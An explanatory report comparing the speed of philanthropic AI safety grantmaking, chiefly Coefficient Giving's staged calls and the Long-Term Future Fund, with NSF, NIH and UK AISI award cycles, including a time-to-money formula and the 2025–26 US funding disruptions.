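# How fast philanthropic AI safety grants are made, compared with government research awards

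## What counts as the turnaround of a grant

Alignment research, the main part of technical AI safety, aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also includes avoiding harmful side effects and keeping systems under human oversight in its definition. AI companies pay their own staff to do this work, while researchers at universities, at nonprofits or on their own depend largely on grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the biggest grantmaker. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest kept by a grant platform, puts its 2025 giving in the field at about $409 million, including areas such as security and training. Much smaller funders include Longview Philanthropy, the foundation Macroscopic,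 Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many of them to individuals, until it began to close in August 2026 and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. Among government funders, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports university work on AI robustness and control, and AISI runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million pool of public, philanthropic and company money.

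These funders quote turnaround times ranging from days to most of a year, but the figures often measure different things. One funder counts from the application deadline to a recommendation, while another counts from the day it receives an application to the day it approves the grant. Neither figure includes the wait for payment, which matters to a researcher who needs the money for rent. A fair comparison has to use the same start and end points for every funder.

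### The stages of an award

An award goes through six stages. The researcher waits for a call, if the funder takes applications only at set times, and then writes the proposal. Reviewers assess it, and someone with the authority decides whether to fund it. If the answer is yes, the funder does its due diligence (legal, financial and background checks before paying) and the two sides sign an agreement. The funder then pays the money.

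NSF's chart for applicants allows 90 days for preparing a proposal, six months from receipt until a division director agrees with the program officer's recommendation, and 30 days for the grants office's work. The agency's best-known promise, described in its *How We Make Funding Decisions*, covers only the second stage: NSF tries to tell applicants within six months whether it has declined their proposals or recommended them for funding. After a recommendation, NSF may still examine the budget and the applicant's finances and accounting system, and the grants office can decline the proposal. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, has separate periods for the decision and the signing. According to the University of Cambridge's *Preparing and setting up an EC grant*, successful applicants usually hear within five months of the deadline and then have three more months to sign.

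*Turnaround* is the time from submitting an application to receiving a decision. *Time to money* runs from the day a project is ready to apply to the day the researcher can spend the funds, so it includes the wait for a call for proposals and the wait for payment. Some funders first ask for an expression of interest, a short application they use to decide whether to invite a full proposal. For these funders, turnaround should start when the applicant submits the expression of interest, because the applicant starts waiting then.

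A funder can have a short turnaround but a long time to money. The European Innovation Council, an EU body that backs start-ups, chose 65 companies in October 2021 from a round that had closed in June, a turnaround of about four months. It planned to pay them two to four months later. According to Science|Business' *Commission says European Innovation Council grant logjam to end in June*, the first grants arrived only in April, about six months after the decision, and 22 of the 65 companies had the money at the time of the report. Another 30 had asked for a mix of grant and equity and were still waiting for the Commission to confirm that the legal requirements were met.

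Small private grants can get stuck at the same point. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), an outgoing manager's retrospective on the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, says that grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy took disproportionate time because they were legally complex. A university has a grants office and audited accounts, so it is easier to check than a person working from home, even when its grant is a hundred times larger.

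### Waiting for the deadline

The wait for a call is the stage that published figures almost always leave out, and a little arithmetic gives its size. Suppose a funder holds a grant round, a cycle with one deadline after which it judges all applications together, every *T* months. It needs *R* months to review and decide, and *P* months to finish its checks and pay. A researcher becomes ready to apply on a random day. That day is equally likely to fall anywhere between two deadlines, so the wait for the next one lies between nothing and *T* months and averages *T*/2. Hence:

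average time to money = *T*/2 + *R* + *P*

The wait is shortest, *R* + *P*, for an applicant who is ready on the day of the deadline, and longest, *T* + *R* + *P*, for one who is ready the day after. With rolling applications, which a funder accepts at any time and judges as they arrive, *T* is zero, so every applicant waits *R* + *P*. The table gives examples for some invented funders, with all figures in months.

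| Invented funder | *T* | *R* | *P* | Turnaround | Average time to money | Best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual round | 12 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 5 and 17 |
| Annual round, fast review | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 and 14 |
| Two rounds a year | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 and 11 |
| Rolling, slow review | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Rolling, fast review | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 and 2 |

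The annual funder's turnaround is less than three times that of the fast rolling fund, but its average time to money is more than five times as long. The annual funder could save applicants three months on average either by cutting its review from four months to one, which is hard on the reviewers, or by adding a second round each year. Only the shorter review would reduce its turnaround figure. An annual funder that reviews in one month also has a quarter of the turnaround of a rolling fund that reviews in four, but its average applicant gets money three months later.

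Refusals widen the gap. Each refusal by the annual funder delays an applicant by 12 months, until the next deadline, while a refusal by the fast rolling fund delays them by six weeks plus the time it takes to revise. Writing time does not affect the gap. If a proposal takes a month to write, it adds a month to the average at every funder, because the day the researcher finishes is as random as the day the idea came.

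How well the formula fits depends on whether applicants become ready at random times. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the new fund's founding announcement, says that opportunities "rarely arrive on a given schedule" and that some people who cannot get money in time will take a PhD place or a secure job. Random readiness is plausible for somebody between jobs or a group that has just met, but much less so for a professor, who knows the date of next year's deadline and can have a proposal ready for it. The *T*/2 drops out for the professor. Part of the remaining wait may be harmless too, because academics often start a funded project in the academic year after the award, once the university has rearranged their teaching. The formula therefore gives the length of a wait, but not how much harm the wait does.

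Rolling funds do not always have a *T* of zero, either. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors fund projects together, keeps its form open all year but, according to Manifund, carries applications over into the next round, so applicants still have to wait for a round. A fund that judges applications as they arrive can also close temporarily. EA Funds, the group of donor-supported funds that housed the Long-Term Future Fund (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources), once stopped making grants for June and July. It told applicants that it would not process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August, so someone who was ready on 10 May faced a wait of at least 83 days. If applications arrive evenly over the year, the closure adds only about nine days to the average wait. In the discussion of *EA Funds grantmaking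 pause runs 1 June–31 July*, one prospective applicant was unsure which stage "processed" referred to, having first assumed that it meant due diligence and payout and that evaluation would continue as normal.

### Targets, medians and means

A published time may be a target, a measurement or one applicant's account. Targets are the weakest evidence, partly because funders attach them to different events. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a Berlin programme that started in September 2026, aims to reply within 21 days, but the reply may be an invitation to a call. Funders can also miss their targets. Schmidt Sciences had promised to decide by summer 2026 on two calls for proposals that closed in May, and Manifund found no announced winners by 1 November, though some applicants may already have heard. Lightcone Commons had published no results by that date, yet one grantee, the prediction-market company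 Manifold Markets, was already saying publicly that it had been promised $275,000. Outsiders who rely on announcements will therefore tend to overestimate a funder's turnaround.

When waits are measured, the choice of average matters. Suppose a fund receives ten applications on one day and answers them after 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 days. It meets its 30-day target half the time, the median (midpoint) wait is 45 days, and the mean is 53. If a legal problem holds up the last case for 400 days, the mean rises to 81 but the median doesn't change. In *EAIF is now more funding constrained*, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build up the effective altruism community, guessed that the median wait was around four weeks and thought a mean "somewhat uninformative" because some cases run into substantial delays. The median is the better description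 of a typical applicant's wait, but it hides the delays that an anxious applicant most wants to know about.

Leaving out undecided applications also makes a fund look faster than it is. Suppose the invented fund calculates its figures on day 40, when five applications have been answered after 10 to 30 days and five are still open. If it excludes the open ones, it reports a median of 20 days, but the true median for all ten is 45. Quick cases finish first, so counting only finished cases overrepresents them, and the bias is worst when a fund is growing or has a backlog.

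*Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund* (2024), Igor Ivanov's complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum about a single application, shows that an applicant and a funder can disagree about whether a decision has been made. Ivanov applied on 20 October and considered himself still waiting for a final decision on 8 March, 140 days later. A manager replied under the post that the fund had rejected the original request at the end of January and had then begun to explore a different arrangement, which would make the turnaround about 100 days. Because the two sides dispute what the fund decided, the case is poor evidence of how fast the fund usually was.

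Other applicants described their own long waits, and a manager replied with figures for all of EA Funds. Applications from the previous 30 days had a mean turnaround of 14 days and a median of 15, compared with 23 and 20 for the previous 60 days and 25 and 20 for the previous 90. The manager warned that the 30-day figures were volatile because they included applications that had not closed. A commenter pointed out that the 30-day figures were bound to be low, since nobody who applied within the last month could have waited longer than a month.

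Another commenter asked whether the fund was treating open applications as if they had closed that day. If it was, the 30-day figures are compatible with a fund that decided nothing all month. If applications arrived at a steady rate and none were decided, their ages would be spread evenly from 0 to 30 days, giving a mean and median of 15, almost exactly the figures in the thread. The 90-day figures are better evidence, because the same idle fund would have shown a mean and median of 45. The manager also said that counting only resolved applications, or only open ones, generally moved the results by no more than ten days, which could be as much as half of a 20-day median.

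The fund counted a withdrawn application as finished on the day the applicant pulled out. A critic objected that this made the fund look faster than it was, because someone who gives up waiting has never received a decision. The manager thought the effect was less than a day, though the fund did not record why people withdrew.

The critic of the 30-day window also proposed a decent remedy in the thread. The fund would count only applications at least three months old, state what share of them still had no answer, and publish the 20th, 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles, noting whether the count included hopeless applications rejected on sight. Waiting three months has little downside, because the median for applications filed on the same day is known once more than half have an answer, however long the others take.

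The note on early rejections matters most for programmes with two stages. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the first round of the Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 for full proposals and funded 60. Roughly seven in eight applicants were rejected at the first stage, so the median wait for all applicants would be the wait for an early rejection. A researcher who hopes to be funded needs the median for funded projects and the date of payment.

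## Government award cycles and what makes them long

Two of the biggest US federal funders of university research, NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), publish the steps of an award and how long they expect most of them to take. NSF is directly relevant to alignment research. NIH funds medical research, but its fixed calendar makes it easy to see how the months are spent. Most of the steps exist to give applicants an equal chance or to account for public money, and a private donor can skip many of them.

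### A proposal at the National Science Foundation

NSF's research grants go to organisations, so the first delay may come before there is a proposal. The applicant's organisation needs an active entry in SAM, the federal register of bodies that receive government money, and NSF recommends having this in place at least 90 days before submitting. Universities registered years ago. A new alignment nonprofit may not have, but it can register while it writes its proposal, for which NSF allows 90 days or more. The long notice also helps researchers who have no contacts at the agency and would otherwise hear about a call too late.

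Programme officers, the scientists who run NSF's competitions, first check that a proposal follows the rules on format and content, and may return it without review if it does not. They then look for at least three experts outside the agency to review it. According to NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023), close to 98% of proposals had outside review in fiscal year 2021 (October 2020 to September 2021). Panels alone judged about 69% of proposals, with an average of 3.8 reviewers per proposal. Another 23% went to both a panel and individual reviewers, with an average of 4.8. At 3.8 reviewers per proposal, a competition with 100 proposals needs about 380 reviews from people with other jobs.

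The programme officer must also exclude reviewers with a disqualifying conflict of interest, which in a small field can rule out many of the people who understand the proposal best. Alignment research has a small community and deals with rapidly developing technologies. In February 2026 Micah Cheatham, NSF's chief management officer, told the agency's governing board that NSF had difficulty recruiting reviewers in fields with either characteristic, according to *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026).

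Reviewers advise the programme officer, who weighs their opinions against other aims, such as a varied portfolio or support for a new area, and can turn down a proposal with top scores. If the division director agrees with a recommendation to fund, the file goes to the grants office. Only a grants officer can commit the government's money, so a researcher who has heard good news from a programme officer does not yet have an award to hire staff with. NSF warns that this step may take longer than the usual 30 days for organisations with no NSF award in the previous five years, and for awards that involve another agency or a private funder.

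NSF has measured its decision times in two ways. Its *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* gives the share of proposals that the agency declined or recommended within 182 days, and its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* gives the average time to a decision.

| Fiscal year | Target share within 182 days | Actual share | Average months to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
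| 2020 | 75% | 68% | not given |
| 2021 | 75% | 65% | 5.83 |
| 2022 | 75% | 66% | 5.80 |
| 2023 | 70% | 70% | 5.60 |
| 2024 | 70% | 66% | 5.87 |
| 2025 | none | not given | 6.49 |

In 2024, the latest year with published figures, 66% of applicants got a decision within six months. NSF met its target for this share once in five years, in 2023, after lowering the target. Since fiscal year 2026 it has aimed instead for an average of six months or less, which it describes as a way to improve accountability. The new target looks easier to meet, because NSF would have met it in every year from 2021 to 2024, although 30% to 35% of applicants waited longer than six months in each of those years. NSF's leaders haven't entirely dropped the old measure, and told the board in February 2026 that they wanted 75% of applicants to have a decision within six months.

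The formula for average time to money gives about 13 months for a competition held once a year, made up of six months waiting for the deadline, 5.9 months for the decision (the 2024 average) and one month for the grants office. It gives about seven months for NSF programmes that have no fixed deadline. Refusals add much more time. Researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award they receive, and in 2020 only 36% of new investigators won their first NSF award at the first attempt. If a researcher sent those 2.3 proposals one after another, the decisions alone would take 13.5 months. Many researchers have several proposals under review at once, which shortens the wait but adds to the reviewers' work.

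### Philanthropic money on NSF's timetable

In 2023 NSF ran a competition that put philanthropic money for AI safety through this system. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of basic research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that has paid for much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, was also a partner. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two fiscal years, so Open Philanthropy's share was about a quarter if the $5 million counted towards that total.

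NSF posted the call on 27 February 2023 and set deadlines of 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. Applicants for the first deadline had 88 days to write, two fewer than NSF's usual minimum. At the end of October, about 158 days after that deadline and eight months after the call opened, NSF announced the first awards, $10.9 million for 11 projects. NSF had meant to use money from fiscal year 2023, which ended on 30 September, so it probably settled many of the awards some weeks before it announced them.

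The competition was fairly quick by NSF's standards. NSF warns that a private funder can lengthen the paperwork, but this round stayed within six months. The two deadlines were 235 days apart, so a researcher who became ready at a random time between them waited about 118 days on average to apply. Adding the 158 days from deadline to announcement gives an average of about nine months. The call listed no later deadline for a researcher who became ready on 17 January 2024.

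The philanthropic money came with NSF's conditions too. Only US universities and certain US nonprofits could apply, which excluded independent researchers and groups abroad. The project description could be up to 15 pages long and needed separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the validation. NSF returned proposals without review if any of these sections was missing. Applicants listed everyone involved, including unpaid consultants and advisory committee members, so that staff could choose reviewers without conflicts. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

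All 11 awards went to university teams, at institutions ranging from Harvard to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. Funding a competition that established professors already know, with a published deadline they can plan around, is a sensible way for a donor to get them to take up AI safety. But it doesn't help a researcher who needs three months' salary.

### NSF's quick grants

NSF has two types of award that are faster because it can review them internally, without having to assemble a panel. RAPID grants are for urgent research, such as collecting data after an earthquake before the evidence disappears. EAGER grants are for early work on untested ideas that might lead to major advances. Under NSF's proposal guide, applicants can request up to $200,000 over one year for RAPID and up to $300,000 over two years for EAGER. They must talk to a programme officer before submitting either.

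The conversation beforehand also filters out unsuitable ideas, because a programme officer can turn one down within days, before anyone has written a full proposal. But researchers who don't know whom to call have a harder time than they would in an open competition. An unproven alignment method would fit EAGER better than RAPID, since RAPID is for work that an event has made urgent.

It is hard to establish how fast the two routes are in practice, because NSF's performance report gives one average across all its programmes, with no separate time for RAPID or EAGER. Skipping the panel removes only part of the wait, since an award still goes through the division's approval and the grants office after internal review. Few proposals take these routes. Nearly 98% of proposals had outside review in 2021, which leaves only about 2% for internal review alone, including other categories such as travel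 grants. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a scheme called AI Exploration in 2018, with a target of starting projects within three months of announcing a topic.

### A proposal at the National Institutes of Health

NIH takes most applications three times a year, and the submission date largely determines the rest of the schedule. The R01 is NIH's standard grant for projects that investigators propose. For an R01 application submitted on the June deadline, NIH's *Standard Due Dates* lists scientific review in October or November, an advisory council meeting in January and an earliest start in April, ten months after the deadline. Projects submitted in early October can start in July at the earliest, after nine months, and those submitted in early February can start in September or December, after seven or ten.

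Little of this time is spent reading the proposal. The June application waits four months or more for its review group to meet, then two or three months for the council and about three more for the start date. K&L Gates' *NIH Committed Unlawful Impoundment* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that two bodies examine each application because NIH separates scientific judgement from advice on what an institute should fund. A group of scientists first assesses how much the project is likely to influence its field. The relevant institute's advisory council then makes recommendations, and the institute makes the final decision. Neither body sits continuously, so an application that just misses one meeting has to wait for the next.

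NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, tells applicants that an award typically takes between 8 and 20 months from the due date, even for applications that succeed on the first try. The lower figure roughly matches the scheduled timeline, and the upper one allows for budget problems and other delays after review. Deadlines are four months apart, so a researcher who is ready at a random time waits two months on average for the next one, which brings the average total wait for funding to between 10 and 22 months.

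The yearly budget can also delay awards. Congress normally funds agencies one fiscal year at a time, and an agency must then obligate the money, which means legally committing it to particular grants. When the year begins without a budget, agencies work on stopgap funding and cannot be sure how much they will have, so a proposal that has passed every review may still have to wait for Congress. NSF was on stopgap funding in the winter of 2025–26. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, a law signed on 12 November 2025 funded the agency only until 30 January, at the previous year's level.

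### What 2025 and 2026 did to the timetable

A formality can stall awards, as it did in the first disruption under the second Trump administration. NIH review groups have to announce their meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. When the administration stopped publishing the notices in early 2025, the groups could not meet and new awards stalled. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump administration illegally axed NIH grants, government watchdog says* dates the pause from late January to early March. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that NIH awarded about $8 billion less between February and June than in the same months of 2024, and concluded that the administration had illegally withheld money. The health department replied that NIH had caught up on reviews quickly, with 837 meetings held or scheduled between 24 March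 and 30 June, 186 more than a year earlier. Extra meetings clear the review backlog, but awards still have to get through the later stages.

Those stages had become slower. In NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026), Jennifer Troyer, who ran grant operations at NIH's genome institute until the end of 2025, says awards used to pass through a step called Status 19 in minutes. Then awards she had already signed began to come back stopped, flagged by the health department, the White House or its budget office. According to internal data in NOTUS's *‘Graveyard for Grants’*, about 8% of new awards were sitting at that step for between two and seven weeks, and the share of first-time awards that reached recipients within a week had fallen from around 11% to 2%.

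A wait of four or five weeks for 8% of new awards adds an average of only two or three days across all new awards. The true average must be higher, because the awards counted were still waiting. Even so, the extra check looks like a serious problem for a minority of grants but a poor explanation for an agency-wide delay.

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which according to K&L Gates requires the president's appointees to evaluate grant awards. This adds a political review after the scientific one across the government, including at NSF. The order also tells the White House budget office to revise the rules for all federal grants. NSF therefore postponed its new proposal guide and issued a supplement to the old one, which has applied to proposals since 8 December 2025, according to Health Research's *NSF Policy Notice*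 (2026). NSF's published averages combine every stage up to the decision, so they do not yet show how many days the appointees' evaluation adds.

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2026) found from award records that NIH could not obligate any money for the first seven weeks of the fiscal year. Congress did not finish the year's spending bill until 3 February. The shutdown also delayed review meetings for months, according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026). By then NIH had lost thousands of staff, and one institute warned that it might leave as much as $500 million unspent because it had too few people to process grants. NIH had also begun using software to scan proposals for terms such as "racism" and "vaccination refusal", and some researchers had to rework flagged proposals.

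By the end of March 2026, NIH had made 54% fewer new and competing awards than at the same point two years earlier, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). In early July it was still 42 days behind its average pace for 2021 to 2024, according to NPR, almost the same as its 44-day lag in 2025, although a health department spokesperson had told reporters in April that funding timelines were back to their usual pattern. NIH caught up by the end of September, after obligating $6.6 billion in August alone. It spent its whole grants budget and finished with 15,680 new and competing awards, only 2% fewer than in 2024. The main harm to these applicants in 2026 was delay, but 2025 had been worse, with 19% fewer such awards than the year before.

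The 42 and 44 days describe how far NIH's spending lagged behind its normal schedule, not how long individual applicants waited. AAMC also found that the time from application to award had increased, which fits the lag, but delays varied between applicants. A scientist whose grant slipped from December to August waited far more than six extra weeks, while others had no delay.

NSF fell behind by more and did not catch up. Cheatham said in February 2026 that the agency had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier, mostly because people had accepted an offer to resign. Its average time to decision had already risen by about 19 days in fiscal year 2025. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) uses data from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants, to show that NSF had made 2,179 awards in the fiscal year by 5 July 2026, compared with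 an average of 5,865 by that date in 2021 to 2024. The computing directorate, which ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had made 474 awards, compared with a usual 838. By mid-September NSF's total had reached 6,200, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026), which used the same tracker. About two-thirds of those awards came in the ten or so weeks after 5 July. In 2021 to 2024, slightly less than half of the year's awards came after that date.

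A fall in the number of NSF awards is weaker evidence of delay than it looks, because two budget changes also reduced the number of new grants. NSF used to spread many grants over several annual instalments, but it now mostly pays the full sum at the start, so the same budget covers fewer new projects. It also moved $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account that its core programmes could not use. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Nature*, gives both explanations. Some applicants will therefore have been refused rather than kept waiting.

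Direct evidence on waiting comes from one university official, whom Agarwal quotes without naming the institution. The university's NSF proposals had been in review for an average of 207 days, and those selected for awards had waited an average of 395. One university can't represent the whole country, and an average that includes open cases will change as they close. But NSF's published average of six and a half months combines refusals with awards. If funded proposals take much longer than the rest, as these figures suggest, a successful applicant's wait can approach a year. Universities often use their own money to cover the period of waiting, and Agarwal reports that many are now running out of it.

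NSF has tried to speed up its review with rules that took effect on 15 December 2025. They cut the minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and made panels optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. Since proposals had nearly four reviewers on average in 2021, the lower minimum will help mainly where a programme officer is waiting for a third review. Cheatham also promised revised conflict-of-interest rules and fewer, broader calls for proposals. Fewer calls mean less work for a smaller staff, but applicants gain only if the remaining calls come around often or stay open all year. Otherwise, they could wait longer for a deadline even if review is faster.

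### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a government programme built for AI safety research, and the institute has more freedom than NSF to design the process around the field. It opened the first round at the end of July 2025, closed first-stage applications in September and announced the 60 funded projects in February 2026, about five months after the first-stage deadline and about seven months after the call opened. Some applicants probably heard before the public announcement.

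Safe Learning-Enabled Systems took eight months from call to announcement, and its turnaround was about five months, like the British programme's. The British programme was therefore only slightly faster, but it had more than 800 applications. Because of its short first stage, about 700 applicants did not have to write full proposals and expert reviewers did not have to read them. But the remaining applicants had to write a second time, and this second round of writing and reading took up part of the five months.

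The institute's money is also less tied to one country's universities than NSF's, and its first awards went to teams in eight countries. The institute planned to open a second round in summer 2026, about a year after the first. With rounds a year apart, an applicant who is ready at a random time waits an average of six months for the next one to open, longer than the institute took to choose its first 60 projects.

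## Staged review by professional staff at Coefficient Giving

The 2025 call for technical AI safety research from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began with a short application, as Britain's Alignment Project did. But Open Philanthropy's staff read each application as it came in, without waiting for a round to close. Staff, rather than outside experts, also investigated the proposals and recommended grants.

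### How the 2025 call worked

Under Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which staff expected to answer within two weeks. If staff liked the idea, they asked for research plans, a timeline, a budget and details of the organisation. These documents and a short video call were usually enough for a small request. Larger requests needed more discussion, but staff aimed to decide on any full proposal within about two months. Open Philanthropy paid grants only after legal due diligence. It expected grants to range typically from $50,000 to $5 million, and to spend roughly $40 million over five months.

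The two stages save work because most of the effort comes after the first one. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a general guide for all its programmes, estimates that a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. If 100 people each spent an hour on the expression of interest and staff invited 20 to continue, the applicants would spend 500 hours altogether. If all 100 went through the full process, they would spend 2,000 hours, and staff would have five times as many investigations to run. The 80 who were not invited would also hear within two weeks and could apply elsewhere. But the first stage can lengthen a successful applicant's wait by up to two weeks.

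The table compares the call's published times with the payment times Coefficient Giving measured in 2024 across all its grants, including those outside AI.

| Step | Time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the expression of interest | 2 weeks | target |
| Writing the full proposal | up to 6 weeks | recommendation |
| Decision on the full proposal | about 2 months | target |
| Payment to an individual or a US nonprofit | 22 days | median |
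| Payment to a nonprofit abroad | 40 days | median |
| Payment to a US university | 50 days | median |
| Payment to a university abroad | 76 days | median |

If staff met both targets, an applicant who took the full six weeks to write would get a decision about 117 days after sending the expression of interest. Payment would follow on about day 139 for an individual and day 167 for a researcher at a US university. Staff would have the application for about 75 of the 117 days, compared with an average of about 179 days at NSF in 2024. This comparison favours Open Philanthropy because it sets a target against a measured average. The process guide gives measured figures only for the payment stage.

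Other funders have adopted similar targets. The first application for Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* call, open until 23 October 2026, should take less than an hour. The foundation expects to reply within four weeks and make a final decision within eight.

### Where the time still goes

Coefficient Giving generally recommends grants to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs its own legal checks and then pays. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving has conditionally approved have gone through, so an applicant can be nearly certain of the money after conditional approval. But according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a grant does not cover expenses from before its effective date, which by default is the day the last party signs, so an organisation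 that hires someone earlier has to pay the salary for that period from other funds.

Grants to individuals were a burden for the Long-Term Future Fund, but Coefficient Giving paid individuals as fast as US nonprofits and in less than half the time it took to pay US universities. This may be because a simple grantee could answer the logistics email in about an hour, while a university might need a few weeks to confirm the details, according to an older version of Open Philanthropy's process guide. Universities also have to accept a 10% cap on indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for administration and buildings. Some can meet the cap only by taking the money as a gift through a separate office.

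For a US charity, the only usual check is to confirm its status in the tax authority's database. A foreign nonprofit normally has to go through one of two compliance procedures, which commonly take 45 to 90 days, and staff screen its leaders against sanctions lists. Some foreign charities already hold a certificate that Coefficient Giving can buy, which may be why the median for foreign charities is only 40 days. The exact starting point of these medians is unclear because the guide describes it both as formal approval and as "Stage 3", which is conditional approval in the current list of stages. The older version seems to have had no stage before the investigation, so formal approval was probably the third stage when staff first wrote that label.

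Larger grants and new organisations take longer to investigate. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months, well beyond the 2025 call's two-month target. New organisations faced more due diligence and a higher bar in that call. To be funded as organisations, they must also legally exist and have a bank account in their own name, though an established charity can sometimes receive the money for them as a fiscal sponsor.

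Applications to the call closed on 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July for people whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit. Staff would still read new submissions, but set a high bar for them and warned that replies would be slower, because most of the team had moved on to the later stages. Open Philanthropy then dropped its July deadline for full proposals so that they would arrive more gradually. It kept considering them into August and September, with a bar that rose as staff moved to other projects.

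Published decision times can also put off people seeking small grants. On an earlier Open Philanthropy form, staff expected to make most decisions in three months or less, and told people asking for more than $500,000 to expect the full three months or more. In an online discussion of one small project, an outsider assumed from experience with funders' estimates that a decision would take about three months. A member of the team, which made many grants of less than $100,000, guessed that it would have taken significantly less, especially if the applicant had marked the project as urgent. The outsider accepted that three months was reasonable for requests above $500,000. Nobody had processed an application for the project, so the guess isn't evidence of how long small grants took. Publishing separate times for each size of grant would keep estimates meant for large grants from sending researchers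 with small projects elsewhere.

### Faster decisions and a closed call

Technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, in more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving partly credits its 2025 call, for which it changed its approval process so that the team could move faster. In September 2026 it described a broader effort to speed up its grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. The organisation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

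Coefficient Giving's staff have shortened investigations and removed steps, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving's main example is a $10 million grant, approved 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

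Twelve days is very fast for a $10 million grant, but the case is unusual because the applicant has a Fields Medal, and the figure covers the time to approval, not payment. The post doesn't give a median wait for applicants. The growth in spending is also weak evidence of speed, because much of it comes from bigger grants, which don't necessarily shorten the wait for someone who needs $80,000. Of all the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety, biosecurity and similar risks, most were made in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

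Over the same period, Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had invited expressions of interest from individuals and organisations worldwide, with a listed deadline of 25 January 2026. Staff stopped running it so that they could look for founders of organisations they thought the field lacked.

Coefficient Giving now searches for founders through a public programme, Project Tailwind, which offers three levels of funding. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to scale one up. Staff invite promising candidates to submit a proposal and may send the strongest straight to a short pitch meeting. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises a "rapid decision" after the meeting and payment shortly afterwards,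 but gives no number of days. Founders whose work goes well can apply for more money after three months, so they need not wait until their funding runs out.

Staff do not expect to answer every submission to Tailwind. They automatically filter out proposals that have no direct link to catastrophic risks from AI or that their systems flag as written by AI, and they may stop taking submissions if too many arrive. In 2025, every applicant who met the deadline could expect an answer within two weeks.

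### The dispute over a shortage of grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs a team of AI grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, attributed the closure to limited staff time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) argued that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can find and vet projects for them. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Creating a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. He wanted to do all three but lacked the capacity.

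Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted this in the comments. He could immediately name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million, among them MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people from the community for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these, using common-sense judgement. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it is too hard to do well, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

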